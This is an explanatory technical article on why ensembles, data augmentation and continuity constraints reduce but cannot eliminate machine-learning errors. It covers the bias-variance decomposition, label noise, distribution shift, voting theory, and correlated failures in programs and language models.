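# Ensembles, data augmentation and continuity constraints: how they reduce AI errors and why none can rule them out

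## How models trained on data come to make errors

Machine learning builds a program, called a model, by fitting it to examples instead of having someone write its rules. These models recognise objects in photographs, write software and answer questions, and all of them make some mistakes. Engineers have three standard remedies. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, or of several runs of one model. Data augmentation adds altered or generated examples to the training data. A continuity constraint limits how much a model's output can change when its input changes a little. Each can lower the error rate, but none brings it to zero, in large part because of how training works.

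The strongest models of late 2026 still make errors on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models (models trained mainly on text, which answer in words) on 544 questions that people typically solve in about a minute. One question is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. The researchers also computed how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it tried each of the four variants four times. By that standard, the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

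Some of that drop occurs simply because more tries give more chances to fail. GPT-6.2 Astra is wrong on 2.2% of single tries. If tries failed independently at that rate, all sixteen would succeed about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). The measured 92.4% is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in a few questions that the model gets wrong nearly every time. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six of its recorded tries, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right. Asking again can help only with the questions a model sometimes gets right. Switching to another model may not help with the others either. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

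These error rates do not represent everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had answered wrongly. Mistakes in reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. People who tried one question from each family once, with pen and paper, got 90.8% right, even after the researchers had removed every question that fewer than three in four people could solve.

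### Fitting a sample

Much of the theory of error developed around image classification. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, contains 60,000 small pictures, each labeled as one of ten classes (airplane, cat, ship and so on). The model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a picture's pixel values and outputs a score for each class. A loss function turns the gap between that output and the label into a single number, which is small when the model is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the average loss on the training examples.

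A language model learns in much the same way, except that the labels come from the text itself. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the first stage of training as fitting a probability distribution to a large body of text. The loss on a piece of text $x$ is $-\log \hat p(x)$, where $\hat p(x)$ is the probability the model gave it. A word given probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss falls as the model's output comes to resemble the text, whether or not the text is true.

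What users want, though, is right answers on inputs that were not in the training data. Statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with this problem, supposes that training examples and future inputs all come independently from one source of probabilities, the data distribution, written $D$. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, lay out the two quantities that matter for a classifier $h$ and a training sample $S$:

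$$L_S(h) = \frac{\text{examples in } S \text{ that } h \text{ gets wrong}}{\text{examples in } S}, \qquad L_D(h) = P_{(X,Y)\sim D}\,[\,h(X)\neq Y\,].$$

$L_S$ is the error on the sample, which can be counted. $L_D$ is the error rate, the probability of a wrong answer on a new input from $D$. It can't be computed directly because $D$ is unknown. The generalization gap is the difference between $L_S$ and $L_D$.

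A low error on the training sample is weak evidence by itself that a model will be accurate on new data. A lookup table that stores every training picture with its label, and answers "cat" to everything else, makes no errors on the sample. Neural networks can do something close to this. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced the labels of CIFAR-10 with random ones and found that networks still learned to reproduce every label. Because random labels have no pattern to learn, such a network would be wrong nine times in ten on new pictures labeled the same way.

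Networks of the same kind, given the correct labels, also fit their sample perfectly, yet they do well on new pictures, which is hard to explain. Classical theory derives a small gap between the error on the sample and the error on new data from a restriction on the class of models that training can choose from, but modern networks belong to classes so large that the resulting bounds are too loose to rule anything out. Newer theories hold that training favours the simplest of the many models that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem links the simplicity of an individual model to a small gap. Until there is such a theorem, developers have to measure the error rate on examples held back from training, and because these are finite in number, the result is an estimate with some uncertainty.

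### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose many teams each collect their own sample from $D$ and train the same kind of model on it. Their models will differ. Where the prediction is a number and the loss is the squared distance from the true value, the expected error at an input $x$ splits into three parts, a result that *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) credits to Geman and colleagues in 1992:

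$$E\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{(\bar f(x)-f^*(x))^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{E\big[(\hat f(x)-\bar f(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{E\big[(y-f^*(x))^2\big]}_{\text{noise}}$$

Here $y$ is the true value, $\hat f$ is one team's model, $\bar f$ is the average of all the teams' models, and $f^*$ is the best possible prediction. *On Generalization and Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) defines bias as the distance between the models' average prediction and the best one, variance as the scatter of individual models around their own average, and noise, the only term that does not depend on the model, as the scatter of the true values around the best prediction.

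For example, a bus ride takes either 9 or 11 minutes, with equal probability, and the available data can't be used to predict which. The best prediction is 10, and its expected squared error of 1 is the noise. Three models, each fitted to a different sample, predict 10, 13 and 16. If these are the only possible models, their average prediction is 13, so the squared bias is 3² = 9 and the variance is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6. A model picked at random from the three therefore has an expected squared error of 9 + 6 + 1 = 16. Calculating each model's expected squared error separately gives 1, 10 and 37, which also average 16. Using the average prediction of 13 reduces the expected squared error to 10, because averaging removes the variance but leaves the squared bias and the noise.

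Ensembles, data augmentation and continuity constraints are all meant to reduce variance, but none of them can reduce the error that comes from noise. Data augmentation adds examples, so the model depends less on which ones happened to be in the sample. It is also meant to reduce the bias that arises when the sample lacks whole kinds of case. A continuity constraint keeps the model's output from changing sharply to fit individual examples, but it can add bias where the right answer does change abruptly.

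The split between bias and variance is less clean for answers that are simply right or wrong, as *A Modern Take* notes, but the ideas carry over. Bias becomes a tendency to settle on one particular wrong answer, and variance a tendency to switch between answers. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured both in language models from 2025. They asked a fixed model the same question at least 30 times, rather than training new copies, and counted the scatter between runs as variance. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. When they averaged the outputs of $E$ runs of OpenAI's o4-mini on a set of science questions, variance fell in proportion to $1/E$ and bias did not change.

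### Where the data fall short

In *High-Dimensional Separability for One- and Few-Shot Learning*, Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues (2021) name uncertainty in the training data and the training process as the universal cause of AI errors, since the dataset does not cover everything that can happen in the real world.

The plainest is too few examples. Some facts follow from no pattern, so a model can get them right only if they turn up often enough in its training data. Kalai and colleagues use birthdays to make the point. Einstein's appears in a great many documents, while a private person's may appear once, in an obituary. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, for Kalai's own birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. (Data are not always to blame. The same model miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" on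 ten trials out of ten, whereas its sibling DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, counts letters reliably. Assuming the two had similar training data, the fault there lay with the model.)

Wrong labels are another source of errors, and a surprisingly large one. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and image models have usually been judged by their accuracy on its 50,000 validation images for over a decade. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained annotators relabelled all of these images and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) examines the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers it tested get wrong. Among those with a settled annotation, 61% had a wrong label, and only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind of image wanted for a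 hard test. The overall share of wrong labels is also uncertain, since an earlier relabelling puts it at 15.7% and the two efforts agree on only 86% of the images.

Tests for language models have the same problem. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 physics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of expert-level questions, and found that the official answers to 16 were incorrect or physically impossible. Some apparent model errors are therefore errors in the answer key. Wrong labels in training data do a different kind of damage, because a network can learn them as readily as right ones. The 2016 experiments included partly corrupted labels, and the networks fitted those perfectly too.

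Sometimes the input does not determine the answer. Volkov and colleagues found that 33.3% of ImageNet's validation images show objects from more than one class and that 3.8% show none. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk and a sweatshirt. An image's original label typically reflects the search query that retrieved it. Another photograph shows a snake that could belong to either of two nearly identical species, and the annotators identified it only by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A model given only the pixels cannot do this, so the ambiguity counts as noise in the decomposition.

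The sample also misses some kinds of case. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the question had changed a key detail, and the model solved the well-known version of a riddle or accepted a false premise. Even very large samples can miss rare events. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), on a method that uses past conversations to forecast how a new model will behave, gives the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of 1 million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one instance.

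All of this assumes that the data distribution stays the same. A change in it is called distribution shift, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes three forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to each input stays the same, as when a model trained on daylight photographs is given photographs taken at night. In label shift, the mix of answers changes, as when a diagnostic model trained in summer is used in flu season. In concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes, as when an election changes who is prime minister. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) hypothesizes that language models withstand covariate shift very well and that the harm comes from wrong labels and concept shift.

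*Available Guardrails* (2026) measured this problem on CLINC, a collection of requests to an automated assistant, some of which fall outside anything the assistant can do. Such requests made up 6.25% of the evaluation pool and 18.18% of the official test mixture. With these requests at 30%, a policy tuned on the old mixture was right on only 75.3% of the requests it accepted. Correcting for the exact new proportions brought that back to 93.5%, but the system then accepted fewer than half of all requests. Concept shift, in which the correct labels change but the inputs look the same, proved worse. Only new labels can reveal it, and at a fairly modest severity the recalibrated system declined every request.

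### Three meanings of "guarantee"

A guarantee here means a proved statement about a model's errors, together with the conditions under which it holds. People use the word for at least three different statements.

The most demanding standard is that a model makes no error on any input. Some systems meet it. Kalai and colleagues describe one that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no errors because someone has settled in advance every answer it can give. A model that has to generalize from a sample can make errors because many functions fit the sample but differ elsewhere, and the sample alone cannot determine which one is right.

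A more modest statement puts the error rate below a stated level with a stated confidence. In symbols,

$$P_{S}\,[\,L_D(h) \le \epsilon\,] \ge 1-\delta,$$

where the outer probability is over the luck of the sample. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a procedure that issues such statements will be mistaken for at most one sample in twenty, and when it is not mistaken the model errs on at most one new input in a hundred. Nothing in the formula identifies that input. A model that is always wrong about one rare disease, and right about everything else, satisfies it as long as the disease accounts for no more than 1% of cases. The statement also covers only inputs from $D$. Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues (2024), in *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees*, point out that the classical bounds no longer apply once the conditions of use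 differ statistically from those of the sample. Their own bounds make no assumption about what the distribution looks like, but they still need new inputs to come from the same one.

The remaining statement is that the model gives the same answer for every input within a distance $r$ of a particular input $x$. This guarantee doesn't depend on a data distribution, and it holds without exception within that distance. However, the answer can still be wrong. For example, a classifier that labels every picture "cat" satisfies the guarantee for every $x$ and $r$, but mislabels every picture of a dog.

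## How averaging and voting reduce error

An ensemble can be right more often than any of its members, as long as the members tend to be wrong on different inputs. Suppose three members vote on yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right, which has probability 0.8³ = 0.512, or when exactly two are, which has probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. That adds up to 89.6%, so the vote makes about half as many mistakes as a single member. With nine such members, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

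The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result, the jury theorem, in 1785. As Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023) explain in *When are ensembles really effective?*, the majority becomes more reliable as jurors join if they decide independently and each is right with the same probability, above one half. If that probability is below one half, adding jurors makes the majority less reliable. For example, three voters who are each right 40% of the time reach a majority that is right only 35.2% of the time.

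Most of the gain depends on independence. Suppose the three 80% voters answer 100 questions and each makes 20 mistakes. If no two of them err on the same question, the majority is right on all 100. If they all err on the same 20, the vote is no better than one voter. The vote does worst when exactly two voters err on each missed question, because the 60 mistakes then make the majority wrong on 30 questions. In a large ensemble whose mistakes always involve just over half the members, the vote's error rate approaches twice that of the average member, which Theisen and colleagues give as the worst possible case.

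They exclude such cases with a condition they call competence. For any share $t$ up to one half, inputs on which between $t$ and half of the members err must be at least as common as inputs on which between half and $1-t$ of them err. A competent ensemble's vote is never worse than its average member, and the condition held on all the tasks they checked. But the members of a competent ensemble need not err independently. When 15 of 18 language models failed the same spatial puzzle in *Humanity's First Exam*, no majority of them could have been right.

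### The variance that averaging leaves

The same limit appears when the predictions are numbers and the ensemble averages them. Take $M$ predictors, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two of them, so that each pair has covariance $\rho\sigma^2$. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are $M$ of the former and $M(M-1)$ of the latter, and dividing the sum by $M$ divides its variance by $M^2$:

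$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\hat f_i\Big)=\frac{M\sigma^2+M(M-1)\rho\sigma^2}{M^2}=\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{M}.$$

As $M$ grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, but $\rho\sigma^2$ stays the same. In the bus example, the variance was 6. If the models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging three of them reduces the variance to 4 and averaging ten reduces it to 3.3, but averaging more can never reduce it below 3.

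Teams that each collected their own sample would have $\rho = 0$, and averaging enough of their models would remove the variance entirely. The members of an ensemble usually learn from one sample, though, so its accidents affect them all. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) separate the two parts in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, which analyses a simplified model of training. In their formula the squared error of an $M$-member ensemble is

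$$C_{\text{cross}}+\frac{C_{\text{self}}-C_{\text{cross}}}{M},$$

where $C_{\text{self}}$ is one member's expected squared error and $C_{\text{cross}}$ is the expected product of two members' errors on the same input. $C_{\text{cross}}$ contains the bias and also the error that comes from training on the same examples. They then trained 20 small language models on the same text and averaged the outputs of more and more of them. The removable part of the loss fell roughly as $1/M$, as the formula predicts, and the rest stayed.

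### Disagreement and diversity

A different calculation starts from the members' actual predictions on a single input. Let $q_1,\dots,q_M$ be the predictions, $\bar q$ their average and $y$ the true value. Then

$$(\bar q-y)^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_i(q_i-y)^2-\frac{1}{M}\sum_i(q_i-\bar q)^2 .$$

The ensemble's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus their disagreement, which is their average squared distance from the mean prediction. Krogh and Vedelsby proved this result, called the ambiguity decomposition, in 1994. Suppose the three bus models predict 10, 13 and 16 minutes and the ride takes 9. Their squared errors are 1, 16 and 49, which average 22. Their mean prediction is 13, so their disagreement is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6. The mean prediction has a squared error of 16, which equals 22 − 6.

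Since disagreement can't be negative, the ensemble is never worse than its average member. It can be worse than its best member, as in this example, where the model that predicted 10 has an error of only 1. Often, though, the ensemble is more accurate than even its best member. In *Enhanced accuracy through ensembling of randomly initialized auto-regressive models for time-dependent PDEs*, a 2025 paper on networks that predict how physical systems evolve, the ensemble's average error over three datasets was 15% below that of the best member and 33% below that of the worst.

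The decomposition holds only for squared error and a plain average. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extended it to a family of loss functions that includes cross-entropy, the loss used to train most classifiers and language models. Taking the expectation over training samples, they proved that

$$\text{expected loss}=\text{noise}+\text{average bias}+\text{average variance}-\text{diversity},$$

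where diversity is the expected disagreement among the members. The rule for combining outputs has to match the loss. For cross-entropy, the right rule is to multiply the members' probabilities for each answer, take the $M$-th root and rescale the results so that they sum to one. Two models that give an answer probabilities of 0.7 and 0.97 then yield 0.896, whereas a plain average would yield 0.835. A plain average still has a loss no greater than the members' average, but the size of the gain then depends on which answer is correct.

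When all the members are of one type, diversity equals the variance that combining them removes. For equally correlated predictors and squared error, averaging reduces the variance from $\sigma^2$ by $(1-\rho)(1-1/M)\sigma^2$ and leaves the bias unchanged. Members of different types can also offset each other's biases. If one type tends to predict 13 minutes for a ride whose best prediction is 10, and another tends to predict 7, each has a squared bias of 9, but their average has no bias.

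More diversity doesn't always make an ensemble better, because changing the members to make them disagree also changes their bias and variance. Wood and colleagues compared an ensemble of small networks with one of larger networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The small networks were more diverse, but the larger ones made the better ensemble because their average bias and variance were lower.

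None of this carries over directly to counting right and wrong answers. Suppose two members label a picture "cat" and one labels it "dog". If it shows a cat, voting reduces the error from 1/3, the members' average, to 0. If it shows a dog, voting raises the error from 2/3 to 1, even though the members disagree just as much. Wood and colleagues proved that when error is counted this way, the difference between the members' average error and the ensemble's depends on the correct label, whatever the rule for combining answers. The gain from a vote therefore can't be worked out from the members' answers alone.

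### Making the members differ

The classic methods were built around decision trees, models that apply a series of tests to an input's features to reach an output. A deep tree can fit its training examples closely, so its bias is low, but a slightly different sample can produce a very different tree. Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, produces varied trees by training each one on a new sample drawn with replacement from the original examples, so some examples appear several times and about 37% do not appear. It then combines the trees' outputs by voting or averaging, which reduces variance and leaves bias almost unchanged. When Wood and colleagues bagged trees to predict Californian house prices, the trees' average bias and average variance stayed constant as more trees were added, and the growth in diversity accounted for all of the improvement.

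Bagged trees still resemble each other, because a feature that predicts well tends to appear near the top of every tree. Random forests, which Breiman introduced in 2001, also restrict the trees to random subsets of the features. This makes individual trees worse, but it lowers $\rho$ and therefore the floor in the variance formula. The restriction improves the ensemble only when there are enough trees to average over. In a comparison on MNIST, a small random forest did worse than bagging and a larger one did better.

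Boosting trains its members in sequence, giving each new member more training emphasis on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. The members can be as simple as "stumps", which classify an example using a single test. A stump has a large bias because one test can't describe a complicated boundary between classes, but a weighted vote of many stumps can. Boosting can therefore reduce bias, which bagging can't. Its effect on variance is harder to summarise. Wood and colleagues found that the members' average bias and variance both changed during boosting, because later members specialised in different parts of the data.

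The same concentration on mistakes makes boosting sensitive to wrong labels. In AdaBoost, the best-known version, each training example has a weight. If a new member's weighted error is $\epsilon$, the examples it got wrong gain weight relative to the others by a factor of $(1-\epsilon)/\epsilon$, which is 4 when $\epsilon = 0.2$. A picture of a cat labelled "dog" counts as a mistake whenever a member correctly classifies it as a cat, so after five such rounds it has 4⁵ = 1,024 times the weight of an example that every member got right. Much of the later members' training then goes toward reproducing the wrong label. Bagging does not give misclassified examples more weight, and a mislabelled example is missing from more than a third of its samples.

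Deep ensembles, common since 2017, combine neural networks of the same design trained on the same data. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and usually in the order of the training examples. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that either source of randomness alone works nearly as well as both together. Averaging the networks' predictions reduces the variance that comes from this randomness, but it doesn't remove errors that come from their shared bias or dataset.

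Training several networks from scratch is expensive, so engineers have tried letting the members share most of their weights or most of their training. This tends to make the members less diverse. According to *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), BatchEnsemble, a method that gives each member its own small modification of a shared set of weights, produced almost identical members and performed about as well as a single model. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) trained small language models together for part of the training and then let them continue separately. They measured what they call the spread, the amount by which the ensemble's loss is lower than its members' average loss. By their fitted formula, members that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the spread of fully independent ones.

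### When members disagree enough

How much a vote gains depends on how often the members disagree compared with how often they are wrong. Theisen and colleagues express this as a ratio $r$. Its numerator is the probability that two randomly chosen members give different answers, and its denominator is the average member's error rate. Let $g$ be the proportion of the average error that the vote removes. For a competent ensemble and $K$ possible classes, they proved that

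$$r\;\ge\; g\;\ge\;\frac{2(K-1)}{K}\,r-\frac{3K-4}{K}.$$

With two classes, the lower bound is $r-1$. Suppose the average member is wrong on 10% of inputs. If two members disagree on 6% of inputs, $r$ is 0.6, and the vote can remove at most 60% of the error, so it is still wrong on at least 4% of inputs. If they disagree on 15%, $r$ is 1.5, and the vote removes at least half of the error. Between these values of $r$, the bounds are loose. With ten classes, the lower bound guarantees an improvement only when $r$ exceeds about 1.44.

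In the experiments, $g$ rose almost linearly with $r$. The correlation was at least 0.96 in six of eight settings and about 0.8 in the other two, both of which used a small set of thyroid diagnoses. But the slope varied with the type of model, and the theory doesn't explain why.

The ratio $r$ tends to fall once each member is large enough to fit its training data perfectly. For simple classifiers built on random features, both the ratio and the gain peaked at the size where a perfect fit first became possible, then declined. In tests of ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, every ensemble with a ratio below 1 consisted of networks that fit their training data perfectly. Ensembles trained from 25 copies of BERT, an early language model, also had ratios below 1 on all seven of their language tasks. This decline doesn't occur in random forests because each tree stops growing once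 it classifies all its training examples correctly, so extra capacity has no effect.

### Several models or one larger model

An ensemble of four models takes about four times as much computation to run as one of them, so the natural comparison is with a single larger model. For image classifiers, the larger model did about as well. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared four ResNet18 networks with one WideResNet-18-4, a wider network of a similar type. They used the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, for which lower is better. Both scored about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.210 on CIFAR10.1, a newer set of pictures on which networks do worse. The ensemble and the larger network also improved on a single ResNet18 for much the same pictures. Their improvements had a correlation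 of 0.81 across CIFAR-10 pictures and 0.76 across the newer set.

Abe and colleagues tested ensembles under distribution shift, using a large collection of networks that included 137 trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 on ImageNet. The ensembles were more accurate on shifted data than their members, but no more accurate than a single network with equal accuracy on the original data. Some researchers had expected ensembles to have a particular advantage under shift, because members that agree on familiar inputs might disagree on strange ones. For single networks, accuracy on the original test set predicts accuracy on shifted data quite closely, and the same relationship held for ensembles, including those that mixed different designs.

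The obvious response was to make the members more diverse. For *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles with four different loss terms that rewarded or penalised disagreement. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks, but it made 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks worse, and another 29% showed no significant change. Their explanation is that a large network is already confident and correct on most inputs, where it can disagree only by becoming less accurate or less confident, and the reward can't be aimed only at the inputs where it is wrong. When they assembled more than a thousand ensembles from existing networks, mixing network designs helped slightly, but the best ensembles mostly consisted of the strongest networks, which gave very similar answers. By contrast, the best random forests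 were the most diverse.

Those experiments used image classifiers from before 2023. Newer work on language models is more favourable to ensembles, at least when training data are scarce. Kim and colleagues fixed the training text at 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and estimated how low the loss could go with unlimited computing power. They trained single models of up to 1.4 billion weights, tuned at each size, and extrapolated that the loss would approach 3.43 as the model grew. Adding more models to an ensemble whose members had 300 million weights each would bring the loss towards 3.34, and three members were enough to get below 3.43. Increasing both the size and the number of members lowered the estimated limit to 3.17. But an ensemble of models with 150 million weights each would not have matched the single model's limit, however many members it had.

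These are extrapolations from small experiments, but ensembles also answered questions more accurately. After further training of Llama 3.2 3B, an open language model, on mathematical text, one model averaged 35.8% on three mathematics benchmarks and an ensemble of eight averaged 40.6%. A single model can also retain much of the benefit without the whole ensemble having to be kept running. One model with 300 million weights, trained partly on text that an ensemble of eight had generated, retained 83% of the ensemble's improvement in loss.

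Yang and colleagues found a similar advantage when the ensemble and the single model had about the same total number of weights. They trained language models on the same 100 million tokens for up to 40 passes. With that much repetition, a single model's loss on new text eventually rises because the model fits chance patterns in the sample. Four models with 85 million weights each reached a loss 0.16 lower than one model with twice the width and about 340 million weights. Averaging suppressed the late rise, so the members could benefit from longer training. The comparison probably overstates the ensemble's advantage, because none of the models used weight decay, a penalty on large weights that limits this kind of overfitting. Kim and colleagues did tune that penalty for their single models and still estimated that the lowest reachable loss was lower for ensembles.

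When the data is repeated fewer times, the larger model usually remains the better choice. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared publicly available language models of many sizes. Their fitted curves imply that each doubling in size reduces the spread by 8% to 13%, while the avoidable error that remains after averaging falls faster, by 15% to 20%. If those trends continue, then beyond some size several models will beat one larger model using the same resources. Most of the ensembles they tested had not reached that size, and their exact estimates depend on the unavoidable part of the loss, which is uncertain. When they rewarded disagreement, the individual models got worse by nearly as much as the ensemble gained from their diversity. The ensembles did better on material unlike most of the training text, such as chess games and mathematical proofs, where the spread could be several times as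 large and some ensembles overtook the larger model.

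## Why members of an ensemble fail together

Engineers once hoped that programs written separately would fail independently. In N-version programming, an idea from the 1970s, several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. A computer runs all the versions and uses the output that the majority agree on. If each version rarely fails and the failures are independent, a majority will almost never fail at once. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310's flap controls and railway signals around Gothenburg relied on pairs of separately written programs.

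John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether different programs for the same task fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more. A program failed a test if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program. Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average was about 700 failures. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

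About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program, and every shared fault that Knight and Leveson found affected programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the programs used. Three points lie on a line when the angle between them is either 0° or 180°, and other programmers tested for only one of the two.

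Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment had not tested the method properly because the problem was small, the programmers were students following no required development method, and 200 acceptance tests were too few. Avizienis said a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where failure rates were available, and that the critics' experiments had never tested for independence. A NASA study of 20 programs also found that failures were not independent, although it used a development method close to the one the critics recommended and had one of the critics on its team. Knight and Leveson added that different faults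 can cause failures on the same input, so the critics could not determine whether failures were independent by counting identical faults. They claimed only that independence did not hold for this problem, not that voting was useless.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They used the original specification and 69 combinations of agent, language model and programming language, of which 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected under independence. Majority voting still helped a lot, cutting failures from 387 for the average program to 131 for the average group of three, and about two thirds of the possible groups never failed. But if the programs had failed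 independently at the same individual rates, the average group would have failed only about 0.3 times.

### The co-failure rate

The co-failure rate, written $\beta$, is the share of inputs on which every member of an ensemble is wrong. It limits the accuracy of any rule that outputs one of the members' answers. Majority voting is such a rule. So is a router, which chooses one model for each question, and a cascade, which tries a cheap model first and passes the question to a stronger one if the first seems unsure. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives a short proof. Let $A$ be the event that every member is wrong, so that $P(A)=\beta$. Whenever $A$ occurs, the rule outputs a member's answer, and that answer is wrong. Therefore

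$$P(\text{output is right})\;\le\;1-P(A)\;=\;1-\beta .$$

A perfect selector picks a right answer whenever any member has one, so its accuracy would be exactly $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is the share of inputs on which every member is wrong. If the best single member is wrong on a share $e$ of inputs, no rule that chooses one member's answer can improve on that member's accuracy by more than $e-\beta$. This limit does not apply to rules that construct a new answer, such as averaging, which can be right when every member is wrong.

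The correlations between pairs of members determine the variance of their average, as the previous section showed, but they don't determine $\beta$. Suppose that models A, B and C answer yes-or-no questions. Each is wrong on half of them, and the errors of any two are independent, so any two are wrong together on a quarter of the questions. All of this is true in each of the following cases:

| Which models are wrong | $\beta$ | Accuracy of a perfect selector | Accuracy of a majority vote |
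|---|---|---|---|
| None; A and B; A and C; B and C (each on a quarter of questions) | 0 | 100% | 25% |
| All eight possible combinations (each on an eighth of questions) | 1/8 | 87.5% | 50% |
| Only A; only B; only C; all three (each on a quarter of questions) | 1/4 | 75% | 75% |

When $\beta$ is 0, some model always has the right answer, but the majority is right only when no model errs, which happens a quarter of the time. When $\beta$ is 1/4, the vote is as accurate as any selection rule could be. A low co-failure rate therefore means that at least one member usually has the right answer, but a vote may still miss it.

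### How often language models fail together

The largest study of shared errors is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025). They compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose among them at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Some agreement above chance is to be expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but it still makes a vote among the models less reliable.

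Shared errors also distort evaluation, because developers often use one language model to judge another's answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a judge tends to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than itself, since it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Using a panel of judges from different companies may not solve this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 questions came with labels from 100 people, and the most common label served as the right answer.

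Kohli expressed the result as a number of effective votes. The variance formula for $M$ equally correlated members can be written as $\sigma^2\,(1+(M-1)\rho)/M$. The average of $n$ independent members has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that would average out error as well as the actual panel:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}.$$

The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel of nine was worth $9/(1+8\times 0.391)=9/4.128\approx 2.18$ independent votes. Five judges with the same correlation would be worth 1.95, and a panel of any size could be worth at most $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. By the same method, ten human annotators were worth 5.8 votes, although that estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable.

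The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the questions and its best judge on 71.8%. In a simulation that kept each judge's pattern of mistakes but made the votes independent, the majority was right on about 94%. On two similar datasets the panel did worse than its best judge, scoring 77.7% against 84.2% and 88.7% against 91.2%. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or using a statistical method that estimates each judge's reliability, closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual and simulated panels. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

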